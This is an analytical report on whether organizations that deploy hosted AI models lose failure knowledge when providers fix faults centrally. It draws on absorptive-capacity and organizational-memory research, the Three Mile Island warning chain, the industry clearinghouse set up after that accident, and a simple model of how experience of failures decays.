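# Where knowledge from AI failures ends up, and who can still use it

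## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Many organizations now use AI models that they neither build nor run. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hosts the model on its own computers, and customers send it text or images over the internet and get an answer. When the model has a fault, the company can usually repair it once, on its own computers, and every customer then has the repaired version. With older software, customers often had to install a patch themselves, so they at least knew the patch existed. Central repair is faster and reaches customers who would never have installed a patch, but it is less clear how it affects what customers know about the fault.

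Suppose that an insurer uses such a model to read scanned claim forms. One form shows the date of the accident next to the date of the letter in a table, and for five weeks the model returns the wrong one. Some claims therefore look late, and the insurer rejects them. Two claims handlers notice wrong dates and correct them by hand. Another customer complains to the company that hosts the model, and its engineers find a fault in how the system processes neighboring table cells. They fix it overnight without announcing it, and the wrong dates stop. A year later the insurer starts using the model on garage invoices, which show the price before tax next to the price after tax, and a related fault causes the insurer to overpay for several hundred repairs. One of the two handlers has left by then. The other remembers some trouble with dates but has no reason to connect it with invoices, and the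 insurer has no record of which forms the model misread or why the errors stopped.

In this example the company that hosts the model is the *provider*, an organization that builds or hosts a model and can change it for all customers. The insurer is a *deployer*, an organization that uses a provider's model in its own work or products. The claims handlers are *operators*, the people inside a deployer who run the system or act on its output day to day. The overnight repair is a *central fix*, which the provider makes once and which takes effect for all deployers with little or no action on their part. *Failure knowledge* is what people know about a failure's signs, causes, conditions, consequences and remedy. After the central fix the provider held most of it, the two handlers held a fragment, and the insurer as an organization held almost none. The question is whether this uneven distribution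 matters.

### Three abilities, and a test for each

"Learning from a failure" is too vague to check against evidence, but it covers at least three abilities that an outsider could observe.

A deployer understands a failure if its own people can explain which inputs set it off, what the wrong output looked like, what harm followed and what ended it. To test this, one could give the operators thirty old cases, some affected and some not, and ask them to separate the two groups and give their reason. The insurer would fail because nobody there ever linked the wrong dates to the layout of the table. Operators can pass without knowing anything about neural networks, since "It goes wrong when two similar values are next to each other" is a good enough explanation to sort the cases.

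Anticipating requires more, since it concerns cases that have not happened yet. The evidence is a dated list showing that, before the next fault, the deployer wrote down where a related one might appear and put a check there. A single line about documents with two similar figures side by side would have covered the garage invoices. A deployer could score well by listing everything, so a fair test counts false alarms as well as hits.

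Auditing means that the deployer can check for itself whether the fix worked and whether it caused a regression, which is when a change makes something else worse. To do this, the deployer needs the inputs that failed, the old outputs and a way to run the inputs again. It also helps if the provider allows version pinning, which lets a deployer stay on a fixed, dated version of a model after newer ones come out, so that staff can compare old and new. An outsider would look for a before-and-after comparison that the deployer made on its own cases. A provider's notice that the problem is over is not an audit by the deployer, even if the notice is honest.

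A deployer can have one of these abilities without the others. A hospital with a good set of saved test cases could confirm that a fix worked without knowing what the fault was. Another deployer might receive a thorough postmortem (a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes made after it) and still be unable to audit the repair because the old version no longer exists. Any practice for spreading failure knowledge therefore needs to be judged separately on each ability.

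### Absorptive capacity

An organization may get nothing from the information it receives, so sending information, the usual remedy for ignorance, can fail. The best-known explanation comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), a paper on innovation in firms. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows in related fields.

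Their argument starts with individuals. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already have, so a person with more related concepts learns faster and can do more with the result. In one of the experiments they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned the programming language LISP much more effectively than students who learned LISP as their first language. They also draw on psychologists who found that a person can acquire knowledge in name only and then fail to use it because they lack the context to understand it. Brief exposure does not fix this. The handlers at the insurer could have read every word of the release note "improved table handling" without seeing that it concerned their rejected claims.

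Firms acquire related knowledge mostly unintentionally. Cohen and Levinthal describe absorptive capacity as a by-product of a firm's own research, and also of its manufacturing, since people who run a production line can tell which new methods would suit it. This works as long as the outside knowledge is close to what the firm already does. When it is less closely related, the firm has to spend money and time solely on building its capacity to learn, and Cohen and Levinthal suspect that it often doesn't occur to managers that they could invest in this.

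When outside experts and a firm's staff know very different things, a few of the staff tend to become gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and translate them into terms their colleagues can use. At the insurer, this might be an analyst who reads the provider's notices and knows the claim forms well enough to tell which forms a notice affects. Colleagues still need some background of their own to understand the translation. When a field changes quickly and nobody can predict where in the firm news will matter, a single gatekeeper becomes a bottleneck, and the firm does better to expose a broad range of staff to outside developments.

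This capacity is hard to buy. A firm can hire specialists or consultants, but much of the knowledge that makes outside information useful is about the firm itself, such as its routines, its odd requirements and who knows what. People learn these things by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found long delays before new technical staff became properly integrated. An AI consultant who arrives at the insurer on the day of the invoice trouble would understand models but have no experience with garage invoices.

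The most worrying part of the theory is *lockout*, the state in which an organization that stopped building knowledge in a field can no longer judge or absorb news from it. It comes about in steps:

1. A firm does not invest in knowledge of a fast-moving field, or stops doing so.
2. News from the field goes on arriving, but the staff cannot tell which of it is important, so the firm's beliefs about the field stay where they were.
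3. Because its beliefs have not changed, the firm sees no reason to start investing.
4. New knowledge in the field builds on old knowledge, so catching up becomes more expensive.
5. Even if the firm finally notices what it has missed, the cost of catching up may exceed the benefit, and staying out may be the sensible choice.

This sequence can occur without anyone being lazy or foolish, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to recognize the value of having more.

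Cohen and Levinthal tested only part of this. They combined a survey of research managers in American manufacturing with spending figures from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units in 318 firms. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to be able to learn, plentiful outside knowledge should raise research spending most where that knowledge is hard to absorb. They took basic science to be harder to absorb than applied science because it is not aimed at any firm's needs. The estimates largely fit this prediction. Spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry and, in the same estimation, fell slightly with the relevance of applied science. This is decent indirect evidence that firms spend on research to be able to learn. But the data contain no direct measure of absorptive capacity or of how easy the learning was, and they do not track firms through the steps of lockout,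 which remains a deduction from the theory.

The data are not about failures either, so applying the theory to failures is an extension, and the fit is imperfect. A firm usually wants news of a useful invention, while news of a fault may embarrass both the sender and the receiver. A larger difference is that in the original model, a firm that cannot absorb outside knowledge gets no benefit from it. A central fix benefits the deployer even if no one there has absorbed anything, as when the insurer's dates came out right the next morning.

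Later scholars have criticized how the concept was used. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reported that more than 10,000 works had cited it after twenty years, but described the routines that make up the capacity as still a black box, with very few exceptions. In *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009) reported an earlier criticism that researchers took the concept for granted without stating its assumptions, which damaged the validity of their studies. Their own review of the field found that researchers had focused on tangible outcomes and given rather little attention to how firms organize themselves or to individual people, so the effect of staff turnover, for example, was largely unknown. Using the concept to answer the present question risks circularity, because one could say that any deployer that coped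 well must have had absorptive capacity. The three tests above are meant to guard against this, since an observer can apply them without using the concept.

Volberda and colleagues also describe a refinement that suits providers and deployers well. Research on alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms treated absorptive capacity as relative, a property of a pair of firms in which one teaches and the other learns. How much passes between them depends on how similar their knowledge and practices are. By that account, a bank with its own machine-learning team and a village clinic can learn very different amounts from the same provider's notice. But the notice has to reach them first. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the reactor's manufacturer knew of a hazard that the operators did not know about.

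### Organizational memory

Knowledge that a deployer has absorbed can still get lost. The management scholars Walsh and Ungson supplied the standard vocabulary for this in 1991. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) quotes their definition of organizational memory as "stored information from an organization's history" that people can use in present decisions. Being able to use the information matters as much as storing it, because a record doesn't help with a decision if nobody can find it or thinks to look for it.

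Walsh and Ungson distinguished five places where an organization stores knowledge internally. Individuals remember what happened. Culture holds shared ways of perceiving problems, such as a habit among claims handlers of distrusting any date from a scanned table. "Transformations" are the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as a rule that sends certain forms to a person first. Structure stores knowledge in roles, so a post responsible for checking the model preserves the reason for checking it. "Ecology" is the physical workplace, including a warning taped above the scanner. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, an explainer from a knowledge-management site, also lists storage outside the organization, with former employees, government bodies and competitors. A provider's engineering logs would belong in this category. They may be the fullest record of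 the fault, but the insurer can consult them only if the provider agrees.

Theories of organizational memory had little quantitative evidence behind them. Fiedler and Welpe note that Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative studies of the subject, and that little had changed by the time of their own survey of 122 respondents, mostly from consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. In that survey, firms with more standardized procedures had better organizational memory, and codification, the practice of writing knowledge down and storing it where others can use it, accounted for the entire link. A survey taken at a single time cannot establish causation, but the result is consistent with the insurer's case. The handlers corrected the dates by a private routine that they never wrote down, so only two people knew it, and later only one.

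In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) observe that organizations rely on official procedures plus a stock of exceptions, judgments and repair history that rarely gets into the manual. After an incident, people tend to record a prohibition, such as "do not use the model on this form", which may prevent the same mistake but little else. A better record names the variable that separates the cases that went well from those that went badly. For the insurer, that variable is whether two similar values stand side by side. Staff can then check it on documents nobody had in mind at the time, which makes anticipation possible in the sense used above. Li and Zhao also warn that a permanent failure record with names attached can make people less candid about failures. Their paper is conceptual and proposes a method, so how much better such records work in practice is still unknown.

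### When the technology is itself AI

Two publications from 2026 apply absorptive capacity directly to AI. In *Minds and machines* (2026), Pedota combined a mapping of earlier research with 40 interviews in eight small and medium-sized Italian firms that treat AI as a core asset. From these he derived a capability he calls *cognitive duality*, which combines knowledge of the firm's own field with knowledge of AI, sometimes in one person but more often in experts who work closely together. Field knowledge lets people spot an output that cannot be right, and knowledge of AI lets them work out what to do about it. The chief technology officer of one firm said that a company should be cautious when it begins to trust its algorithm, because changes in its surroundings or its own processes can then alter what the results mean.

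This matters for central fixes because a model can begin to fail a deployer when the deployer changes its forms, customers or products, even if the provider has changed nothing. The provider may have no sign of the failure, so somebody with field knowledge has to notice it. Pedota adds from the earlier literature that most AI systems are opaque, which makes it hard to see when their logic has stopped fitting the circumstances and may reduce what people can learn from using them. All eight firms in his sample both use and sell AI, so they already had the AI expertise that a typical deployer lacks. The interviews therefore illustrate what people with cognitive duality think it is good for, but cannot establish how an insurer or a school fares without it.

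Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, starts from national "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on, and asks what public institutions need to learn from experience with a technology and act on what they learn. Drawing on 72 references, Tran proposes five conditions: institutions must be able to recognize and retain relevant knowledge, pass it across institutional boundaries, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorize a correction, and keep a workable alternative or exit. The first two are close to absorptive capacity and organizational memory. The other three concern power, which the older theory mostly left out.

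Two imagined hospitals show why the account should include power. In one, a committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but no one has a duty to consider the evidence against the current one. Both hospitals could pass all three tests of understanding, anticipating and auditing, yet be unable to do much with the result. Tran lists "dependence on vendors for judgment" among the typical ways institutions fail to turn resources into capability, and observes that reported performance can improve even as an institution becomes more dependent and loses expertise. This is close to the worry about central fixes, though the review does not discuss them. Tran also acknowledges that keeping alternatives open costs money and may reduce efficiency in the short term.

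The review is modest evidence, because Tran chose the sources purposefully, kept no full record of the search, and presents the five conditions as theoretical propositions. It still makes a useful methodological point. An institution may have a sound route to correction that it hasn't yet needed, and it may change supplier because of price rather than because it learned something. A year without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a deployer could handle them.

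### Two rival hypotheses

The ideas so far suggest that central fixes do harm by depriving deployers of experience with failures. This is the lost-experience hypothesis. A deployer that has to cope with a fault on its own collects the failing cases, argues about what they have in common, tries a workaround and watches whether it holds, and it gains failure knowledge in the process. A central fix cuts this work short, and a silent one may prevent it from starting. After some years, the operators have little experience to which they can relate the next notice, the gatekeeper's job looks like an unnecessary expense, and the deployer drifts towards lockout. Studies in other industries have measured both learning from failures and forgetting, and they give the hypothesis some support.

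It also has a weakness, because people can cope with a fault without learning from it. Li and Zhao cite research on front-line staff whose workarounds restored the day's performance but prevented deeper inquiry into recurring problems. The insurer's handlers did the same. Without a central fix, they might have kept correcting dates by hand for years, having more claims rejected and learning nothing more about the fault. The fair comparison is with what a deployer would actually have learned if left alone, which may have been very little.

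According to the division-of-labor hypothesis, deployers do lose experience, but the loss is harmless. Few offices can explain a fault in their elevator, and they are right to leave it to the maintenance company. Similarly, one team with access to the model's internals has fixed the fault better than thousands of deployers would have, and the deployers have spent the time on their own business. Knowledge of an old model also soon becomes useless, because the provider may withdraw by winter a model whose quirks a deployer carefully studied in spring.

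This hypothesis has good support in the same literature. Cohen and Levinthal state that where people can take in outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. They also expect an innovation that comes fully built into equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise to use, and a central fix is about as fully built in as an improvement can be. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* similarly recommends that companies build the lesson of an experience into a work process or a product's design, so that employees have less information to remember.

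How long knowledge from a failure stays useful depends on what it is about. The fact that a certain version confused neighboring table cells is knowledge about the model, and may well be worthless once that version is gone. Other knowledge is about the deployer, such as which of its documents put similar values side by side, how much a wrong date costs a claimant, and which odd pattern a handler noticed first. This knowledge stays true when the model is replaced. The provider mostly doesn't have it, so it can't preserve it for the deployer.

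The answer also depends on how hard the knowledge is to absorb once it arrives. Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own experience to matter more when outside knowledge is complex, fast-moving, poorly codified or not aimed at the firm's needs. They ranked suppliers among the sources whose knowledge is best aimed at those needs, which favors the division of labor, since an AI provider is a supplier. But AI moves very fast, and a notice written for every customer is not aimed at any one of them, so by the same criteria a firm's own experience should matter more.

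The division of labor seems weakest for auditing, because it relies on the provider's fix having worked for the deployer's cases as well as the ones the provider tested. A deployer that cannot check this has to trust the provider whose product failed. That may be reasonable where mistakes do little harm, but it is harder to defend where the deployer has to answer to patients, claimants or a regulator for what the system did.

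The hypotheses lead to different predictions. If lost experience matters, deployers that only received fixes should do worse on the three tests than deployers that helped diagnose the faults or got an account they could use, and the gap should widen over the years. If the division of labor is harmless, the two groups may differ in what they can explain about old faults, but later faults should harm them about equally. Both hypotheses may turn out partly right if deployers can safely forget the model's internals but are harmed when they forget where their own work is exposed. Organizations that investigate faults tend to be those that already had capable staff, so a difference between the groups would not by itself show that central fixes had caused it.

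## Three Mile Island: the manufacturer knew and the operators did not

Babcock and Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, could not repair its customers' plants remotely, so if its engineers found that operators were handling a certain failure wrongly, someone had to tell the operators. Two of its engineers set out to do this in November 1977. Their advice still had not left the company on March 28, 1979, when part of the reactor's core melted after just such a failure. The case shows what can happen when knowledge of a failure stays with a provider that cannot fix the problem centrally. Two official inquiries questioned the people involved under oath, and their records make it possible to trace how the advice moved within the company.

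### A rising water level in a reactor that was losing water

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held.

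A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again when it drops. If the valve sticks open, coolant escapes and the pressure keeps falling. Water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure, so the hot water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rises while the reactor is losing water.

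Low pressure also starts emergency pumps, called high pressure injection, which force more water into the system. Operators had learned to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressurizer until no cushion of steam is left, so they turned the pumps down or off when they saw the water level climbing. When a valve is stuck, this deprives the fuel of the water it needs.

Operators made this mistake on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A false signal had cut off the water supply to the steam generators, which take heat out of the reactor's water. The pressure rose, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the pumps because the water level was rising. After about twenty minutes they realized the valve was open and closed a second valve to stop the leak.

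*Three Mile Island*, the report of an inquiry that Rogovin and Frampton led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the Ohio event and the later accident as almost exact copies. However, the operators at Three Mile Island took about two hours to find and block the leak. The Ohio reactor had also been running at very low power and had not run much before, so its fuel gave off far less heat. Rogovin and Frampton think that without this luck, the Ohio event would very likely have been as severe as the accident at Three Mile Island.

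Several groups investigated the Davis-Besse event within days, and all of them concentrated on the equipment. An NRC inspector concluded that the event had no bearing on the manufacturer's other plants, because their relief valves came from a different supplier. Engineers at NRC headquarters wrote a note asking why the operators had stopped the pumps on the basis of the pressurizer level, but it never reached the inspectors. Two or three weeks after the event, the operators described their difficulties to consultants and the president of the utility, Toledo Edison. One said his training had not prepared him, because he had never seen a leak in which the pressurizer level went up. Nothing came of the meeting, and nobody asked the operators about their difficulties again.

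### Where the warning stopped

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, spent two days at Davis-Besse and then presented the sequence of events to about thirty colleagues in Lynchburg, Virginia. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, told him the operators had cut back the pumps too early and that in other circumstances this could have damaged the core. In October, Kelly heard that operators at the same plant had interfered with the pumps again. He asked the company's simulator instructors, who assured him they taught operators to check pressure and temperature as well as the level. On November 1 he sent seven people a memo that proposed a rule for stopping the pumps and asked for their thoughts. By his account, none of them gave him any feedback.

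The only written reply came from Frank Walters in the customer service department, who had reviewed the event superficially and did not realize that steam had formed in the system. Walters wrote that the operators had acted correctly given their training, and that he and the training department assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, the same assumption that had misled the operators. Kelly could see that Walters had missed the point and that his account of the training contradicted what the instructors had said, but he did not go back to Walters or the instructors. Kelly later agreed at a hearing of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had essentially dismissed the reply and used it only as a reason to take the problem to Dunn (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 1979).

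Dunn wrote to James Taylor, the head of licensing, on February 9, 1978, and warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. Taylor thought procedure changes were a matter for customer service and passed the memo on, so it ended up with Walters. Walters found the proposed rule hard to follow. He also worried that if the pumps filled the system completely, water would pass through the safety valves, which might then fail to close and cause a leak.

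One of Walters's staff worked out a simpler wording with Dunn, who recorded it in a second memo on February 16. It allowed operators to stop the pumps, after a short delay, if the water was more than 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. This was a good rule because water that far below boiling does not produce the steam that makes the level misleading, and operators could follow it without understanding why it worked.

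Kelly and Dunn now believed the matter was settled and the instruction would go out to the plants, but Walters thought only the wording was settled. He asked his colleague to talk to Dunn again about the risk of going solid, but other work took priority and they never met. In August 1978 Walters drafted a memo, which his superior, Don Hallman, signed. It was addressed to Bruce Karrasch, who managed the unit responsible for making the parts of the plant design fit together. The memo contained two specific questions about damage from going solid and ended with a request that Karrasch's unit decide how operators should use the pumps.

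Karrasch noticed the two questions but overlooked the request. He remembered giving the memo to somebody but not who it was. After Hallman contacted him several times, Karrasch looked at it himself in early 1979 and gave a short spoken answer in February or early March. Hallman recalled it as something like "I don't think there is a problem." He later realized this could mean either that the instruction was safe to send or that Dunn had been wrong to worry. Hallman was still trying to reach Karrasch when the accident happened.

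The warning therefore stopped at Karrasch's desk. It had gone to him only because customer service had raised an objection that nobody had answered. Engineers studying another kind of accident found the answer in the fall of 1978, when they concluded that the safety valves could acceptably discharge water. Kelly worked in Karrasch's unit the whole time but did not know the question had reached it. Dunn was on the distribution list for the August memo but could not remember receiving it. Rogovin and Frampton found no evidence of deliberate suppression. They blamed ineffective management and a "gross failure" to communicate by several people, including Kelly and Dunn.

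The company had a form, the "preliminary safety concern", meant to bring such problems to management and get them resolved. Kelly did not use it because he was not sure that there was a safety problem. Dunn planned to use it if his memo had no effect, but he did not because he mistakenly thought that the memo had settled the matter.

On April 4, 1979, a week after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox sent its customers an instruction that drew heavily on Dunn's second memo. Some customers worried about going solid when there was no leak, and on April 17 the company issued a revision that let them stop the pumps in more situations. Walters's objection had therefore been reasonable, but the company needed only two weeks to address it after sending the instruction.

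### How much the manufacturer really knew

Babcock and Wilcox may not have fully understood the hazard it failed to mention. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the company taught the right response to a leak from the water-filled part of the system but did not understand a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer. He says its training put so much weight on not going solid that operators who broke the rule failed their certification exam. He sees Walters's reply to Kelly as confirmation, since Walters stated the mistaken assumption and said the training department shared it.

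Kelly, however, read the simulator procedures and talked to the instructors after the accident, and he testified that they routinely taught that level and pressure could go in different directions. Both men had reasons for their views, since Derivan was defending the operators and Kelly worked for the manufacturer. But operators at two plants made the same choice eighteen months apart, which is hard to explain if the training had made this clear.

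Even Dunn did not recognize the problem when it came up again. In November 1977 Jesse Ebersole, a member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, sent 26 questions to the applicant for another plant that would use a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. One was how the operator interprets the pressurizer level. The company prepared about 52 pages of answers in less than ten days. Dunn wrote the part that should have covered this question, but he left out the answer without noticing and did not connect the question with the concern he had raised with Kelly that fall. Ebersole asked again at a meeting in January 1978, got no satisfactory answer and let it drop.

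Two people at the manufacturer knew that operators were stopping the pumps too soon, but the department that dealt with customers did not grasp why this mattered. The lesson of the failure had not spread among the manufacturer's own staff by the time the company needed to teach it to others.

### Knowledge not sent and knowledge not absorbed

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings. It also examined what the utility, Metropolitan Edison, did with the information it received. It helps to separate two problems when using these findings. Knowledge is *not sent* if someone outside an organization has it but it never reaches the organization, and *not absorbed* if it arrives but does not change what the operators know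 or do.

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before the accident, but the company neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had asked in a report how operators might respond when the water level rose and the pressure fell. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never told its customers about the concern.

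Davis-Besse did not pass on its experience either. In the late summer of 1978 an NRC inspector, James Creswell, went back to the records of the 1977 event and objected to how the operators had stopped the pumps. The plant's superintendent at first defended them. In November the plant added a note to its emergency procedure telling operators to check, before stopping the pumps, that no pressurizer valve was stuck open. This advice could have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but Rogovin and Frampton found no evidence that anyone proposed sending it to another utility, the manufacturer or NRC headquarters.

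Even if such news had come, Metropolitan Edison was poorly prepared to use it. The technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and had not been taught how to screen them. Reports sometimes took several months to reach the right person, and the training department's reviewer often took several more to get to them. Operators had one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

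In one case the manufacturer did send a relevant analysis, which covered a certain kind of small leak. Metropolitan Edison misunderstood it and wrote the misunderstanding into its emergency procedure.

The utility had also failed to learn from its own plant. The relief valve at the same reactor had stuck open about a year before the accident, and the utility responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. But the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, and it added to the confusion when the valve stuck again. The temperature in the pipe behind the valve could also have alerted the operators. A procedure required them to close the second valve if the pipe got hotter than 130°F, but the pipe had been well above that for weeks and they had left the second valve open. These failures count against a simple version of the lost-experience hypothesis, because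 the utility had experienced a stuck valve itself and learned little from it. Davis-Besse did better at learning from its own experience, but this took more than a year and a persistent inspector.

After the accident, Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's office for reactor regulation, considered whether a warning would have helped. Denton (1980), in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, judged that if the NRC had received something as explicit as Dunn's first memo about a year before the accident, it would have informed the plants and required their procedures to warn against stopping the pumps early. He thought this could have avoided the consequences to a large extent, though he called his answer highly subjective and noted that his staff had paid little attention to procedures at the time. The warning would not have corrected other mistakes, such as the shut-off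 backup water supply to the steam generators. Denton also said that the NRC would have given high priority to a formal report from the manufacturer or a utility, while the same information without their endorsement would have had to wait.

By this account, the form of the warning mattered a great deal, because a warning that leaves less for the receiver to work out requires less absorptive capacity. A description of the Ohio event, sent as one more report from another plant, would probably have spent months in Metropolitan Edison's routing system and might have taken up a few minutes of the yearly class. A required change to the emergency procedure that included Dunn's 50-degree rule would have had a much better chance of affecting what the operators did.

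### A clearinghouse for failures

After the accident, the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In early 1980 INPO joined an existing industry center in building a system for sharing experience between plants, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN), and in 1981 INPO took over managing it. The work was centralized partly because there were so many reports to read. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which endorsed the program, pointed out that US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and that screening them all would be expensive and demanding for any single utility.

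INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) lists eight steps in the process. First, utilities send INPO the event reports they already have to file with the NRC. Experienced technical staff at INPO who know the equipment then grade each event as significant, conditionally significant or not significant. They look for signs such as several failures at once, or a single cause that could disable several systems. If the first reviewer grades an event as conditionally significant, it needs further examination, such as checking whether it could happen at plants with a different design. A report graded as not significant goes to a second, independent reviewer, and INPO sets it aside only if both agree.

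For a significant event, INPO quickly sends all the utilities a short report over a computer network. Its staff then investigate further, visiting the plant if necessary, and look for practical remedies. INPO estimated that 3 to 4 percent of events would reach this stage, so the utilities would have perhaps one or two hundred to consider each year instead of thousands. If the analysis shows that plants should act, INPO sends a second report explaining why the event matters and recommending what to do.

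This would probably have caught the Davis-Besse event of 1977, which combined a lost water supply, a stuck valve and a mistaken response by the operators. INPO also committed to reviewing events for problems with procedures, training and human factors as well as hardware, so its reviewers would have had more reason to look beyond the missing part in the valve's control circuit. Each utility names a contact whom INPO can call with questions, and the reviewers can look for patterns across similar events. Nobody had analyzed the nine stuck valves together for the plants that needed to know.

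SEE-IN does less to make sure that plants use the information they receive. INPO's recommendations describe what a change should achieve, and each utility decides whether they apply to its plant and what to change in its equipment, procedures or training. The utilities and INPO are then supposed to report back on what the plants did, and INPO periodically assesses whether the process works. The NRC separately requires utilities to review operating experience. These checks address whether plants use the information, but a utility can report that it has revised a procedure without showing that its operators understand the reason.

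The system was open to its members but fairly closed to everyone else. INPO (1982) wrote in a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the lessons should be fully accessible to all utilities. But when a member of the public asked for the reports that same year, the NRC replied that INPO had provided them in confidence. This arrangement may encourage utilities to be candid with one another while making it harder for outsiders to judge how well they respond.

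Dunn's memos had not reached the operators, and four years after Three Mile Island the flow of information from manufacturers to utilities was still a weak point. In 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the NRC concluded that the industry needed better control and use of information about safety-related components. NUTAC, a committee with representatives from 56 utilities, then designed a further program for exchanging such information and dealing with vendors.

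It is hard to tell how much safer SEE-IN made the plants. The NRC endorsed the program's design when the program was only about two years old, so the endorsement is not evidence that fewer failures recurred. A fall in serious events after 1980 would not be enough evidence either, because operator training, emergency procedures and NRC supervision changed at around the same time. SEE-IN was also meant for every nuclear utility in the country, which leaves no obvious comparison group. A more informative study would take a single recommendation and compare how often the failure recurred at plants that acted on it early and at plants that acted late, though any difference might arise only because the early plants were better run.

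### Davis-Besse in 2002

In 2002 the industry discovered extensive corrosion at Davis-Besse on the head of the reactor vessel, the heavy steel lid above the core. Cooling water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles where the control rod drives pass through the lid. The water contains boric acid, which can eat into steel when it leaks out. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, described the head as a vital barrier against a radioactive release.

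This time the plant had the relevant knowledge. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that staff had "failed to correctly apply key industry information and plant knowledge" about boric acid. After visiting the same plant in 1977, Kelly had already listed boric acid damage to steel pipes among the possible consequences of that year's event.

The staff knew that the nozzles would crack eventually, but their plant was relatively new, and they expected the cracks to show up at other plants first. The NRC replied that the company had gone further and treated cracking as something that could not happen. By the tests proposed earlier in this report, the staff understood the hazard and anticipated it in general terms, but they did not set up a check strict enough to prove them wrong. A good system for sharing failures might encourage this mistake,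 because people who expect to hear about every problem elsewhere can take a lack of news to mean they are safe.

The published findings refer to industry information in general, so the case is evidence about all the arrangements that grew up after 1979, not only SEE-IN. A single case also cannot show how often such warnings fail, because any plants that heeded the same warnings and repaired their nozzles in time would have attracted little attention. It does show that a plant can receive a warning, understand it and still not act on it, even when a regulator is watching. GAO also examined why the NRC had not identified and prevented the corrosion, and recommended that the agency develop additional ways to spot safety problems early. The NRC disagreed with the recommendation.

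## How airlines, rocket makers and surgeons learn from failures

Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island are single cases. To find out how often organizations improve after failing, researchers have counted failures across many organizations over many years and checked which ones later failed less. The best-known of these studies cover airlines, space launches, heart surgery and car recalls.

These studies provide evidence on whether organizations learn from failures elsewhere, whether it matters that they investigate and act themselves, and whether they learn more from large failures than from small ones. None of the studies varied who made the fix, for example by comparing airlines that had solved a problem themselves with airlines that had received the solution from an aircraft manufacturer, so they cannot show directly whether deployers lose anything when fixes are made centrally.

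### A stock of experience that shrinks

Studies like these treat past failures as a stock of experience, which may shrink as people forget. In its simplest form the model is:

K(t) = d × K(t−1) + F(t)

Here K(t) is an organization's stock at the end of year t, F(t) is the number of new failures in that year, and d is the share of the old stock that survives from one year to the next. If d is 1, the organization forgets nothing. If d is below 1, an old failure counts for less every year. The stock then serves to predict the next year's failure rate:

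failure rate(t+1) = a + b × K(t) + other influences

The other influences include the organization's size and age. If b is negative, organizations with a larger stock later failed less often, which researchers call learning.

For an airline with a single accident, the table shows how much of that accident remains in the stock at two values of d.

| Years since the accident | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
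| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

The lesson from an accident loses half its effect in six to seven years if d, the fraction that remains after each year, is 0.9, and in one year if d is 0.5. If the accident at first lowered the airline's expected rate by 0.5 events per 100,000 departures, five years later it would still lower the rate by about 0.3 with d at 0.9, but by less than 0.02 with d at 0.5.

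The lost-experience hypothesis fits this model. An airline that had one accident every year would eventually hold a stock of 10 if d is 0.9, or 2 if d is 0.5. If somebody else then prevented all its accidents, F(t) would be zero and the stock could only shrink. The loss would do harm only when a new failure arose that the old lessons would have helped to prevent.

An important limitation of the model is that K counts failures rather than knowledge. If a manufacturer redesigned a part after an accident and the airline's staff learned nothing, accidents would still become rarer and b would still be negative. A negative b is therefore evidence of improvement, but other evidence is needed to show that the people involved understood anything.

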